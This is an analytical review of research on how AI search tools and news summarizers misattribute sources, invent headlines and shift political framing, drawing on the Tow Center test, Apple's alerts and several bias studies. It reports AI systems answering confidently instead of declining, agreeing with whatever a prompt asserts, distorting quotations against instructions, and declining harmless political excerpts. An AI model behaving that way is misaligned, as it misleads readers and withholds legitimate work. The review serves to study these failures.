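The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how search tools behave when they can't find an article. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. To keep the task easy, they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

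The researchers checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and web address. Across all eight tools, more than 60 percent of the answers were wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent, and Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, had the highest, at 94 percent. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 cited web addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers.

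The tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled uncertainty in 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The two paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, behaved much like Model B. They gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave a definite answer when they could have declined.

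This test matters to the reliability view because the task had almost no political content, and errors such as broken links benefit no party. If tools fail this often at naming the source of a paragraph, a high error rate in their political answers doesn't require a political explanation. Commercial interest didn't explain the failures well either. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a content partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts. But Time magazine, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified best.

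The test is limited as evidence about direction. The researchers did not sort the publishers by political lean, so the published results don't show whether left-leaning and right-leaning outlets lost credit equally often. Some publishers also blocked some of the tools, and the researchers ran each query only once, in February 2025, on products that are now old. Gemini declined excerpts that seemed to concern elections or political figures, even from publishers that allowed it access. These refusals are not distortions, but they show that a company can make its product treat political news differently.

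### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries involve no search, so they show what errors compression can cause by itself. In December 2024, an alert under the BBC's name falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Engadget's *Apple Intelligence notification summaries* report lists two more false BBC alerts. One declared a darts player world champion before he had played the final, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

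CNN's *Apple is pulling its AI-generated notifications for news after generating fake headlines* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Apple's software merged three New York Times articles into one notification that falsely stated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The original headline was about an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, according to Willison (2024). He adds that the summaries seem to come from a model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small enough to run on the phone.

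Only the Netanyahu alert looks political, but both it and the darts alert reported an unfinished event as finished. The first turned an arrest warrant into an arrest, and the second turned a finalist into a champion. Two examples can't establish a general pattern, but they show how a fault with no political content can produce a headline that one side will welcome and the other will resent.

The BBC complained in December. In January, Apple promised to label the summaries more clearly, which critics thought was not enough. After the feature also produced a faulty summary of Washington Post alerts, Apple suspended it for all news and entertainment apps, beginning with a test version of iOS 18.3. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked Apple to keep the feature off until there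 was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26. Users could switch them on separately from summaries of other apps, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. The public release followed in September 2025. Each news summary now carries the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and Apple has explained little about what else it changed.

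The evidence on whether the summaries improved is anecdotal. In *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, a 9to5Mac writer said he used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps but could recall none since the feature's return. In *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26*, a TechRadar writer reported turning the summaries off after still finding occasional errors and, more often, missing details. Apple moved to a new generation of its AI features with iOS 27 in September 2026. There seems to be no published error rate for any version of Apple's news summaries.

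### How far changes of tone cancel out

Showing that errors balance requires counting them in each direction, which examples alone can't do. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) published counts that make this possible in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarize 1,000 interviews broadcast by CNN and the American public radio network NPR. The models, all small or old by now, were GPT-3.5, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the tone of every interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

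The tone changed in 22 to 26 percent of the summaries. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 24.8 percent, which sounds like a serious bias until one separates the two directions. Its summaries moved toward the positive in three ways:

- from negative to neutral in 11.2 percent of cases
- from neutral to positive in 2.9 percent
- from negative to positive in 0.1 percent

The moves toward the positive add up to 14.2 percent. The moves toward the negative add up to 10.6 percent, with 8.6 percent from neutral to negative, 1.9 percent from positive to neutral and 0.1 percent from positive to negative. Most of the change therefore cancels out, and a gross change of 24.8 percent leaves a net change of only 3.6 percentage points toward the positive.

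The table gives the same sums for all four models, with the result of the sign test in the last column.

| Model | Toward positive | Toward negative | Gross change | Net change, in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.2% | 10.6% | 24.8% | 3.6 | about 3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11.6% | 10.3% | 21.9% | 1.3 | about 42% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 12.0% | 10.1% | 22.1% | 1.9 | about 23% |
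| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 26.2% | 6.6 | below 0.1% |

Any lean in the two Llama models could easily be due to chance. Phi-3-mini clearly leans positive. GPT-3.5's lean is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but one such result among four tests is weak evidence. For all four models, the net change is much smaller than the gross change, which is the best numerical support for the view that distortion mostly has no consistent direction.

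This support is limited because the labels may be unreliable. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon product reviews, where its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time, but they did not check it on interviews. If it were equally accurate on interviews and their summaries, and its mistakes on the two were unrelated, about 15 percent of the pairs would contain at least one wrong label. The mistakes are probably related, since the two texts resemble each other. Still, much of the 22 to 26 percent could reflect labeling mistakes rather than changes in tone.

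For every model, more than three-quarters of the changes in label were between neutral and negative. Of the interviews labelled neutral, GPT-3.5 made 86 negative and only 29 positive, and the other three models showed a similar imbalance. The models also moved many negative interviews to neutral, 112 in the case of GPT-3.5, so the figures for neutral interviews don't by themselves show a strong negative slant. A judge that labelled many mildly negative interviews inconsistently would produce changes in both directions without any real change of tone. The researchers would have had to label the same texts several times to find out whether this happened.

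A summary's tone is also separate from the political side it favours. Making a summary more cheerful might help the rent cap if the interview was with Calder Bay's mayor, but hurt it if the interview was with the landlords' spokesman. A set of summaries could therefore be balanced in tone even if they all favoured one party, or lean positive or negative even if they favoured neither.

Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries leaned toward the opening of a text. They cut each interview into thirds and used a program to score how similar the summary was in meaning to each third, with 1 as the maximum. In 4.0 to 6.1 percent of the news summaries, similarity to the first third exceeded similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. All four models' summaries were closer on average to the opening than to the middle or end, though for Phi-3-mini the gap between opening and middle was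 only 0.001. Some of this may be legitimate, because a presenter often opens an interview by explaining what it is about. Either way, the emphasis goes to whoever speaks first, which isn't always the same party.

### Reliability errors that do lean

The main objection to this view is that some failures of reliability have a direction. An outdated answer always favours the earlier state of affairs, for example by saying that a defeated chancellor is still in office. Death tolls usually rise as rescuers work, so an answer that relies on the first reports of a disaster will usually understate how many people died.

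The rent cap in Calder Bay shows how this affects a count of errors. A month before the council voted for a 3 percent cap, the proposal was 5 percent. If 20 out of 100 answers rely on the old article, all 20 make the cap look looser than it is. Under a sign test, the probability of a 20 to 0 split is about one in 524,000. The errors are slanted by any statistical standard, but their only cause is a search engine that returned a month-old article.

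The lean may disappear over many stories. In May 2025, an answer that still named Scholz as chancellor kept a Social Democrat in an office that a Christian Democrat had just taken over. An equally outdated answer in Britain in the summer of 2024 would have kept a Conservative prime minister in place after Labour had won. Across enough countries and years, old pages should help the left about as often as the right. But for a German reader in 2025, every outdated answer about the government erred on the same side. The errors also aren't independent, because one change of government makes hundreds of older pages misleading at once, all in favour of the same party.

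Guesses can also err in a consistent direction. Wrong guesses about a birthday scatter because the date is arbitrary, but when the training text contains a pattern, a model that lacks the facts is likely to follow it. The best evidence comes from Apple's summarizing model. The European research group AI Forensics ran more than 10,000 summaries through the interface that Apple offers to app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The group's *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports a test with 900 ambiguous social situations. The model invented an association that the text did not support in 15 percent of them, and 72 percent of those inventions followed a stereotype. That is a split of about 97 to 38, far more uneven than would be expected by chance if the cases were independent.

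AI Forensics also found a lean in what the model left out. In summaries of 200 artificial news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the person was white, 64 percent when the person was Black and more than 80 percent when the person was Hispanic or Asian. The stories were not real alerts, and stereotypes about ethnicity are not party politics. But the result rules out the strongest version of the reliability view, in which a model's mistakes have no direction at all.

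A third lean depends on the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations for false answers, including that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their judgements rewards agreement. It treats this as a separate source of error from the incentive to guess. An assistant that had learned to agree would lean left for a left-wing user and right for a right-wing one. The errors would cancel out in an audit of both users' answers, even though each user had received a slanted account.

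The reliability view is therefore more convincing about what causes the errors than about whether they favour a side. Old pages, mixed dates and guesses can explain a large share of the errors that the broadcasters found, and none of these causes requires the model to have a political preference. It doesn't follow that the errors balance. Neither the Tow Center nor the critics of Apple's alerts counted errors by political side, and Alessa and colleagues measured tone. The view is weakest on dropped context and loaded wording, where a summary can favour one side without getting a fact or date wrong.

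An audit could test whether the lean comes from outdated pages or from political preference. If outdated pages cause it, the lean should reverse when power changes hands, because the outdated answers will then favour whichever party has just lost. A preference for one party would remain after the election. The audit would have to put the same questions to the same assistants shortly after two changes of government, one in each direction, and compare which side the errors favoured.

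## The view that the summaries favour one political side

A second view is that a political lean in the model leads a summary to keep one side's argument and drop the other's. Old pages and guesses can't explain that choice. A lean in the training text or in the human ratings could affect which facts the model keeps and which words it treats as neutral. In Calder Bay, such a model might repeatedly cut the landlords' forecast from its summaries. Most of the research concerns American news, and researchers who hold this view usually report a lean toward the Democrats.

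### The Polarization Index

Vijay and colleagues made an early case for this view in 2024. They collected 20,344 articles through Google News, mostly from 2022 and 2023, with about 4,000 each on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models each summarized every article three times, producing a default summary with no political perspective requested, a pro-Democratic version and a pro-Republican version, for a total of about 244,000 summaries. Three of the models, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The fourth was Google's larger PaLM-2.

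The researchers reasoned that a neutral default summary should differ equally from both partisan versions. To measure the difference they used classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort texts into groups. For each model and topic, the calculation had four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones.
2. Test it on summaries it has not seen. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so accuracy near 50 percent means that the two kinds are almost indistinguishable.
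3. Do the same with a second classifier for default and pro-Republican summaries.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Polarization Index = accuracy (default vs Democratic) − accuracy (default vs Republican)

Suppose the first classifier is right 60 percent of the time and the second 65 percent. The index is then 60 − 65 = −5 points. The default summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic versions than from the Republican ones, so they must resemble the Democratic versions more. Vijay and colleagues read a negative score as a Democratic lean and a positive score as a Republican one.

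| Polarization Index, in points | Abortion | Guns | Healthcare | Immigration | LGBTQ+ rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −4.30 | −5.21 | −6.14 | −5.66 | −2.98 | −4.86 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.51 | −1.14 | −2.83 | −2.95 | −1.87 | −2.46 |
| PaLM-2 | −2.39 | −9.49 | −4.14 | −0.89 | −2.83 | −3.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.96 | +1.33 | +0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Average | −2.79 | −3.63 | −3.09 | −2.57 | −2.05 | −2.83 |

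The average score was −2.83 points, and the most extreme was −9.49, for PaLM-2 on guns. Vicuna was almost exactly neutral. Eighteen of the 20 individual scores were negative. A sign test would give such a split a probability of about 1 in 2,500, but the scores are not independent, because all four models summarized the same articles.

Sampling error is a better guide to which scores are meaningful. Each classifier sorted about 8,000 summaries, so by a rough calculation chance could produce a score of up to about 1.5 points in either direction. Seven of the 20 scores fall within that range, including all five of Vicuna's. The other 13 are all on the Democratic side, so three of the four models produced default summaries that were harder to tell from the Democratic versions than from the Republican ones.

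In a short version of the study published in 2025, Vijay and colleagues give the example of a story about hoax calls reporting shootings at several schools in New Mexico. The default summary included the claim that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", followed by an argument for it, in almost the same words as the pro-Democratic version. The pro-Republican version was closer to the events and mentioned the police search for the source of the calls. Unless the article itself called for gun control, the default summary added an opinion that favoured one side.

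### What a negative score can mean

A negative score does not establish that a model added a lean, because the researchers never compared a summary with its article. They compared summaries with the model's own partisan writing instead. If the Courier's report on the rent cap were sympathetic to tenants, a faithful default summary would be sympathetic too, and so would resemble the pro-tenant version. The index would then count the reporter's lean as the model's. Vijay and colleagues used a variety of outlets for balance, but they did not report how far individual articles leaned.

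Even a balanced choice of outlets might not solve this problem, because describing some subjects requires words associated with one party. "Violence" and "shooting" were among the words that best distinguished pro-Democratic summaries on guns from pro-Republican ones. A plain report of a school shooting needs both words, so an accurate summary would look somewhat Democratic.

The two partisan requests may also have changed the writing by different amounts. For example, a model might write a balanced default summary of the Calder Bay vote, then change two phrases for both the pro-tenant and pro-landlord versions, but also open the pro-landlord one with "From a free-market perspective". A classifier would identify the pro-landlord version more easily because of that stock opening, so the index would be negative even though the default summary is balanced.

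The word lists suggest that something like this happened. On guns, the words most typical of the pro-Republican summaries included "find", "news", "issue" and "rare", none of which is a conservative talking point. Length is a less convincing explanation. LLaMA's pro-Republican summaries were about 15 words longer than its default ones, and its pro-Democratic summaries about 10 words longer. But PaLM-2's pro-Democratic summaries differed more in length from its default ones than its pro-Republican summaries did, and its score was still negative.

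Another result in the same study suggests that the gap between the parties came mainly from style. When the classifiers were tested on summaries from the model that had supplied their training examples, they were right on average 55.5 percent of the time for Democratic summaries and 58 percent for Republican ones. On other models' summaries, the figures fell to 53 and 53.5 percent, and the gap shrank from about 2.5 points to 0.5. More of the gap should have remained if it had come mainly from political content that all the models shared. Vijay and colleagues emphasize instead that the classifiers still did slightly better than chance on other models' summaries, which they take as a sign that the models share habits.

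These accuracies are also low in absolute terms. Even when the researchers asked for a partisan summary, it was usually hard to tell from the default. A score of −2.83 is the difference between two small differences. It isn't the percentage of summaries that leaned Democratic, and it doesn't measure whether a reader would notice a slant.

Finally, the models are obsolete. Vijay and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already available, because generating so many summaries with them would have been too demanding. Their study is reasonable evidence that "neutral" requests to some early models produced text closer to one party's language, but it can't show that the models moved the articles in that direction, let alone that current products do.

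### Comparing the summary with its article

In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared 500 news articles with summaries from six summarizers, including two versions of GPT-3.5. They used a classifier, based on American political news, to label each article and summary as left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries received a different label from their article.

The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. With text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, 23 percent of summaries moved left and 33 percent moved right. With the version then used in ChatGPT, 17 percent moved left and roughly 45 percent moved right, though the published figures for that version add up to 104 percent. Of the six summarizers, only Pegasus, an older system, produced summaries that moved left more often than right.

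The rightward shift seems to contradict Vijay and colleagues, but it may reflect the mix of articles. An article labelled left can only keep its label or move right, so a collection with many left-leaning articles would shift right even if the summaries' labels were random. The published breakdown does not separate the articles by their starting position. Centrist articles are a fairer test because they can move either way. On those, most of the language models shifted the summaries left, while BRIO, an older summarizer, shifted them right.

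The classifier may account for many of the changes. Liu and colleagues applied it to the reference summaries in two standard collections, CNN/DM and XSum, which researchers treat as examples of good summarizing. The summary's label differed from the article's in 57 percent of cases in CNN/DM, mostly shifting left, and in 61 percent in XSum, overwhelmingly shifting right. Either most of these reference summaries misrepresent their articles' politics, or the classifier is unreliable on short texts.

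One of the paper's examples makes the second explanation more plausible. BRIO produced the sentence "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change" from a mostly neutral article about the 2020 election. The classifier labelled the sentence right-leaning, but few American readers would.

The researchers had people check 150 summaries from P^3SUM, a system they had built to keep an article's political stance. The reviewers judged that 59 percent kept the stance, compared with 54 percent in the automatic test. This supports the finding that summaries often alter an article's stance, but it does not confirm the labels the test gave to individual texts or the direction of the changes.

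A neater design changes only a name in the article. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and compared the summaries. The article's own lean is the same in both versions, so it can't explain any difference. The summarizers they tested consistently gave Trump less emphasis. This is unequal treatment, but it doesn't always hurt him, since a smaller role in a critical article would help him. A swap can also produce an implausible story, such as one in which Biden has Trump's business history, and a model may summarize it differently for that reason.

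### Tests of recent models on fixed articles

The best recent evidence comes from the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues collected in February and March 2026. They used GPT-5.2 to label the attitude of every article and summary toward each party. The browsers usually summarised neutral articles neutrally and toned down many partisan ones, but they toned down some kinds of partisanship more than others.

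| Share of articles whose summary was more neutral | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Articles favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Articles hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Articles hostile to Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |

All three browsers softened hostility to Democrats more often than hostility to Republicans. Edge also removed praise of Republicans much more often than praise of Democrats, while the other two treated praise of the parties almost alike. Both differences favour the Democrats and are the strongest evidence for this view from products in current use.

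Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries to look for an explanation. Articles hostile to Republicans tended to focus on the criticism throughout, so a summary could hardly leave it out. Criticism of Democrats was more often a minor theme in an article that praised Republicans, so a summary could omit it. The labels fit this explanation, since 27 percent of the articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while only 14 percent of those hostile to Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

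This explanation fits Edge's treatment of praise less well. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6 percent of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. In one case, an article argued that it was misleading to blame Trump. Comet reported that argument, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased toward toning down pro-Republican content.

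Those percentages show whether a browser treats the parties alike, but what readers see overall depends on the totals. The next table gives the number of texts favourable to each party minus the number hostile to it, based on the counts that Xia and colleagues published.

| | Balance for Republicans | Change from articles | Balance for Democrats | Change from articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −3,368 | | −1,384 | |
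| Edge summaries | −2,901 | +467 | −807 | +577 |
| Chrome summaries | −2,739 | +629 | −975 | +409 |
| Comet summaries | −2,852 | +516 | −950 | +434 |

Both parties look better in the summaries than in the articles. The Democrats gain more in Edge, but the Republicans gain more in Chrome and Comet because the articles contained much more hostility toward them to soften. A browser can therefore soften hostility toward the Democrats more per article and still improve the Republicans' portrayal more across all its summaries.

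The overall change in ideology was tiny. On a scale from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), Edge's summaries were on average about 0.04 further left than the articles, and Chrome's and Comet's were about 0.01 further right. GPT-5.2's ideology labels matched a human's 80 percent of the time, so labelling errors could easily produce differences of this size.

Shifts on some topics were larger than the small averages. On gender and diversity, 14 percent of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 3 percent right-leaning ones. Summaries also moved left on immigration (10 and 2 percent) and abortion (10 and 4 percent). They moved right on guns, where the browsers gave neutral summaries to 36 percent of left-leaning articles and 28 percent of right-leaning ones. In the earlier study by Vijay and colleagues, summaries about guns had the largest Democratic lean. The newer products may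 behave differently, or the older result may have come partly from the words used to report shootings.

The test is also limited because the researchers left out Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites whose pages the browsers consistently declined to summarize. The cause may have been technical, since Comet cited the user's or organization's settings, but readers of those sites would still have received no summary.

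Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, found even smaller differences between models. They asked versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then measured how similar in meaning each summary was to reports on the same event from a left-leaning outlet and a right-leaning one. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to the right than the other models', and GPT's leaned slightly left. The largest gap between two models was 0.005 on a measure where identical texts score 1.

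Zhang and colleagues didn't report how similar the centrist articles were to the left-leaning and right-leaning reports. If those articles were already closer to one side, a faithful summary would be too. Their comparison is therefore better for ranking the models than for judging how far any of them is from neutral.

### Forum AI's test of chatbots

The largest leans appear in tests that ask chatbots questions instead of giving them an article. In May 2026 Forum AI, a startup that builds evaluations of AI systems, published *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes one such test. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Almost a quarter of the 12,542 answers failed its check for neutrality.

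| | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Direction on election prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | left 16 times as often as right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | left 5 times as often as right | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | left 13 times as often as right | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | right 4 times as often as left | 76% right |

ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors, but its neutrality failures were the most one-sided, so a chatbot's accuracy is a poor guide to its slant. The ratios exclude balanced answers, so ChatGPT's ratio means that it gave 16 left-leaning answers for every right-leaning one.

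The task in these examples was very different from summarizing, because the chatbots were giving judgements and had no article to stay faithful to. When asked about political corruption, ChatGPT first declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist with Trump as "the clearest top case". Grok attributed most of the gap to differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" when asked why fewer women than men enter the technology industry.

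One pair of prompts showed the difference between a model that consistently favours one side and a model that agrees with whatever the prompt says. The first prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and the second stated that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with each statement, so one of its two failures favoured the right and the other favoured the left. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either.

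Forum AI also checked sources and found that about 15 percent of answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. For answers on foreign policy, the share was 35 percent overall, 51 percent for ChatGPT and 44 percent for Grok. Claude cited China's Global Times on what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited Russia's RT on why the American left criticizes Trump. These citations are a serious weakness, but they don't clearly favour the American left or right. They also count toward the study's most quoted figure, that 90 percent of answers about the midterm elections were flawed. That figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and poor sources, so it is not a measure of political bias.

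The grading also calls for caution. Forum AI used its own model judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86 percent of the time. The company acknowledges in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* that there is "little published evidence of validity" for existing model judges of political bias. It also has a commercial interest in the result. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, it presents such judges as the solution, and a finding that the leading chatbots fail makes its product look more necessary.

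Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, formerly led news partnerships at Meta. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, she argues that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework" and that outsiders should evaluate them instead. Outside evaluation is useful for that reason, but Forum AI's grader needs the same scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson told the reporter that the company would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth. The other three companies did not comment.

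Bias in the judge would still not easily explain the whole pattern. A judge too far to the right would tend to rate all four chatbots as too left-wing, but this one placed Grok on the opposite side of neutral from the other three. The difference between Grok and the others is therefore more credible than any chatbot's exact distance from neutral.

A Washington Post test from the same period produced a different result for Grok. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers. The figure was 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93 percent. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning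 one. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of a lean, which may be why they found opposite leans for Grok. In both, ChatGPT leaned left and Gemini did so less. Kennedy and colleagues report that Grok 4 was the most ideologically expressive of their nine models when it wrote summaries.

### Why answers and summaries give different results

The contrast between GPT-5.5's 80 percent and the browsers' shifts of a few hundredths of a point suggests that a model shows less of any political lean when it summarizes an open article than when it answers a question. A summarizer can drop a quotation or soften a verb, but the reporter has already chosen the facts and arguments, which an assistant answering a question has to choose itself. This is an inference, because the tests used different models and measures. To test it, researchers would have to give the same assistant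 both tasks on the same subject and score the results the same way.

When a model combines several sources, its summary may be slanted even if the sources are balanced. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from sets of political opinions, and the articles leaned left even when the opinions were evenly divided. In 33 to 38 percent of the quotations, the models made a supporter of one position express the opposite view, although the instructions forbade distortion. By contrast, *When Bigger Isn't Better* gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarize, and found too much right-leaning content in most of the results. A search assistant that merges several pages does a task more like the ones in these experiments than like a browser's, so its summaries may not share the near balance found in browser summaries.

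## The view that summaries change the framing rather than take a side

People who hold a third view accept that summaries distort the news in a regular way but deny that the pattern is partisan. They argue that a model tones down strong opinions, drops quotations, states tentative findings as settled and sometimes adds a phrase about what the story means, whichever party the article favours. On this view, the summaries would have changed the Calder Bay story in the same ways if the council had abolished a rent cap instead of introducing one.

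This view would explain why a model makes summaries of both left-leaning and right-leaning articles more moderate. The other two views do not easily explain this result. Old pages and guesses would not account for moderation in both directions, and a lean toward one party would not explain why the model also tones down articles that favour that party.

### Center-collapse

Kennedy and colleagues had nine models each label 12,000 American news articles, split equally between left, centre and right. Each model also summarized a separate balanced set of 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) under four instructions, which asked for a faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning summary. Gemini 3 Pro, the model judge, then labelled every summary.

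A left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning summary counted as a success if Gemini gave it the label the instruction requested. A faithful summary succeeded if it received the same label as its article. The faithful version is the closest to a default summary, but the prompt also contained examples of left, centrist and right framing, which an ordinary user would not supply. The table gives the results for the five largest systems.

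| Share of summaries with the expected label | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 95.2% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |

When Gemini did not give a summary the expected label, it usually labelled it centrist. It rarely labelled a summary written to lean left as right-leaning, or the reverse. Most of the models, though not Llama 3.1, also labelled too many articles "centre". Kennedy and colleagues regard this center-collapse as the main failure in both tasks.

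All nine models did worse with the right-leaning instruction than with the left-leaning one. The gap was widest for Ministral 3, one of four smaller models in the test, which succeeded with 72 percent of its left-leaning summaries and 17 percent of its right-leaning ones. This difference is a problem for the view that the shift is politically neutral, because a general pull toward the centre should weaken both instructions about equally. Either the models are worse at writing right-leaning text or Gemini is worse at recognizing it. Kennedy and colleagues did not have people label the summaries, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

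They suggest that safety training may cause center-collapse. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, but overcautious training can make a model refuse harmless requests too. The same caution might lead a model to choose moderate wording on political subjects. Grok 4, which wrote the most partisan summaries, fits this idea because its maker, xAI, emphasizes avoiding needless refusals on controversial subjects.

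Grok's behaviour alone is weak evidence that safety training is the cause, because Grok differs from the other models in many other ways. Limited ability could also explain some of the results. Qwen 3, another of the smaller models, succeeded in only 12 percent of its attempts at a left-leaning summary, and a model that fails to follow an instruction may simply produce a plain summary, which a judge will call centrist. Kennedy and colleagues offer safety training as one possible explanation in their discussion, but their conclusion treats it as established. To test it, they would have had to compare the same model before and after safety training.

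### How far the judge can be trusted

The main objection to these results is that Gemini itself labels too many texts as centrist. On the 12,000 articles, its agreement with the reference labels had a kappa of only 0.205. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

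With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third. A kappa of 0.205 therefore means Gemini chose the reference label for about 47 percent of the articles. A judge with this accuracy would find center-collapse even in summaries that kept all of their articles' ideology.

Gemini's labels matched the reference for 47 percent of whole articles and 41 to 44 percent of the five largest systems' faithful summaries. The gap of about 3 points for Grok's summaries could easily be chance. The two tasks used different articles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent loss of ideology came from the judge or the labels, not from the summarizing.

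The reference labels also have problems. They come from the collection described in *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), which contains 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. Only 3.11 percent of the articles have a different label from their outlet. A left-leaning site's plain account of a council vote may contain nothing left-wing, but if Gemini labelled it centrist, that answer would count as an error. The collection also uses "centre" to mean a centrist ideology, not an absence of bias, but a judge with only three labels has no better choice for a text that expresses no opinion.

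Gemini could detect ideology, however, since it recognized 95 percent of Grok's left-leaning summaries and 83 percent of its right-leaning ones. Because Gemini judged every model's summaries, the lower scores for Claude and DeepSeek probably mean that their partisan summaries were milder than Grok's. This finding concerns summaries that models were asked to slant, and few news readers ask for that.

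Xia and colleagues provide better evidence on default summaries, because their judge, GPT-5.2, labelled both the articles and their summaries. It rated 61 percent of the articles as ideologically neutral, compared with 75 percent of Edge's summaries, 68 percent of Chrome's and 63 percent of Comet's. On average, about 1,650 left-leaning or right-leaning articles received a less partisan summary, while about 440 neutral articles received a partisan one. Random labelling errors alone would have made those two numbers roughly equal. The summaries therefore seem to be more neutral than the articles, unless GPT-5.2 is more likely to label short texts neutral.

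Two of the three browsers also moderated left-leaning and right-leaning articles at similar rates. Chrome moderated 30 percent of left-leaning articles and 28 percent of right-leaning ones, and Comet moderated 21 and 19 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. Edge moderated 34 percent of left-leaning articles but 53 percent of right-leaning ones, which fits much better with the view that summaries favour one side. These results concern summaries of single articles. *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that summaries of several articles at once underrepresented centrist content, which made up only 4 to 22 percent of the output instead of the expected third.

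### The loss of moral language

A summary can also be milder than its source because it leaves out words that express approval or blame. For example, a 2002 article by the Japanese agency Kyodo News quoted campaign groups' harsh criticism of an American climate plan. A summary saying only that the groups had criticized the plan would be accurate but would omit how harsh they were. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) uses this case to introduce a test of how much moral language summaries keep.

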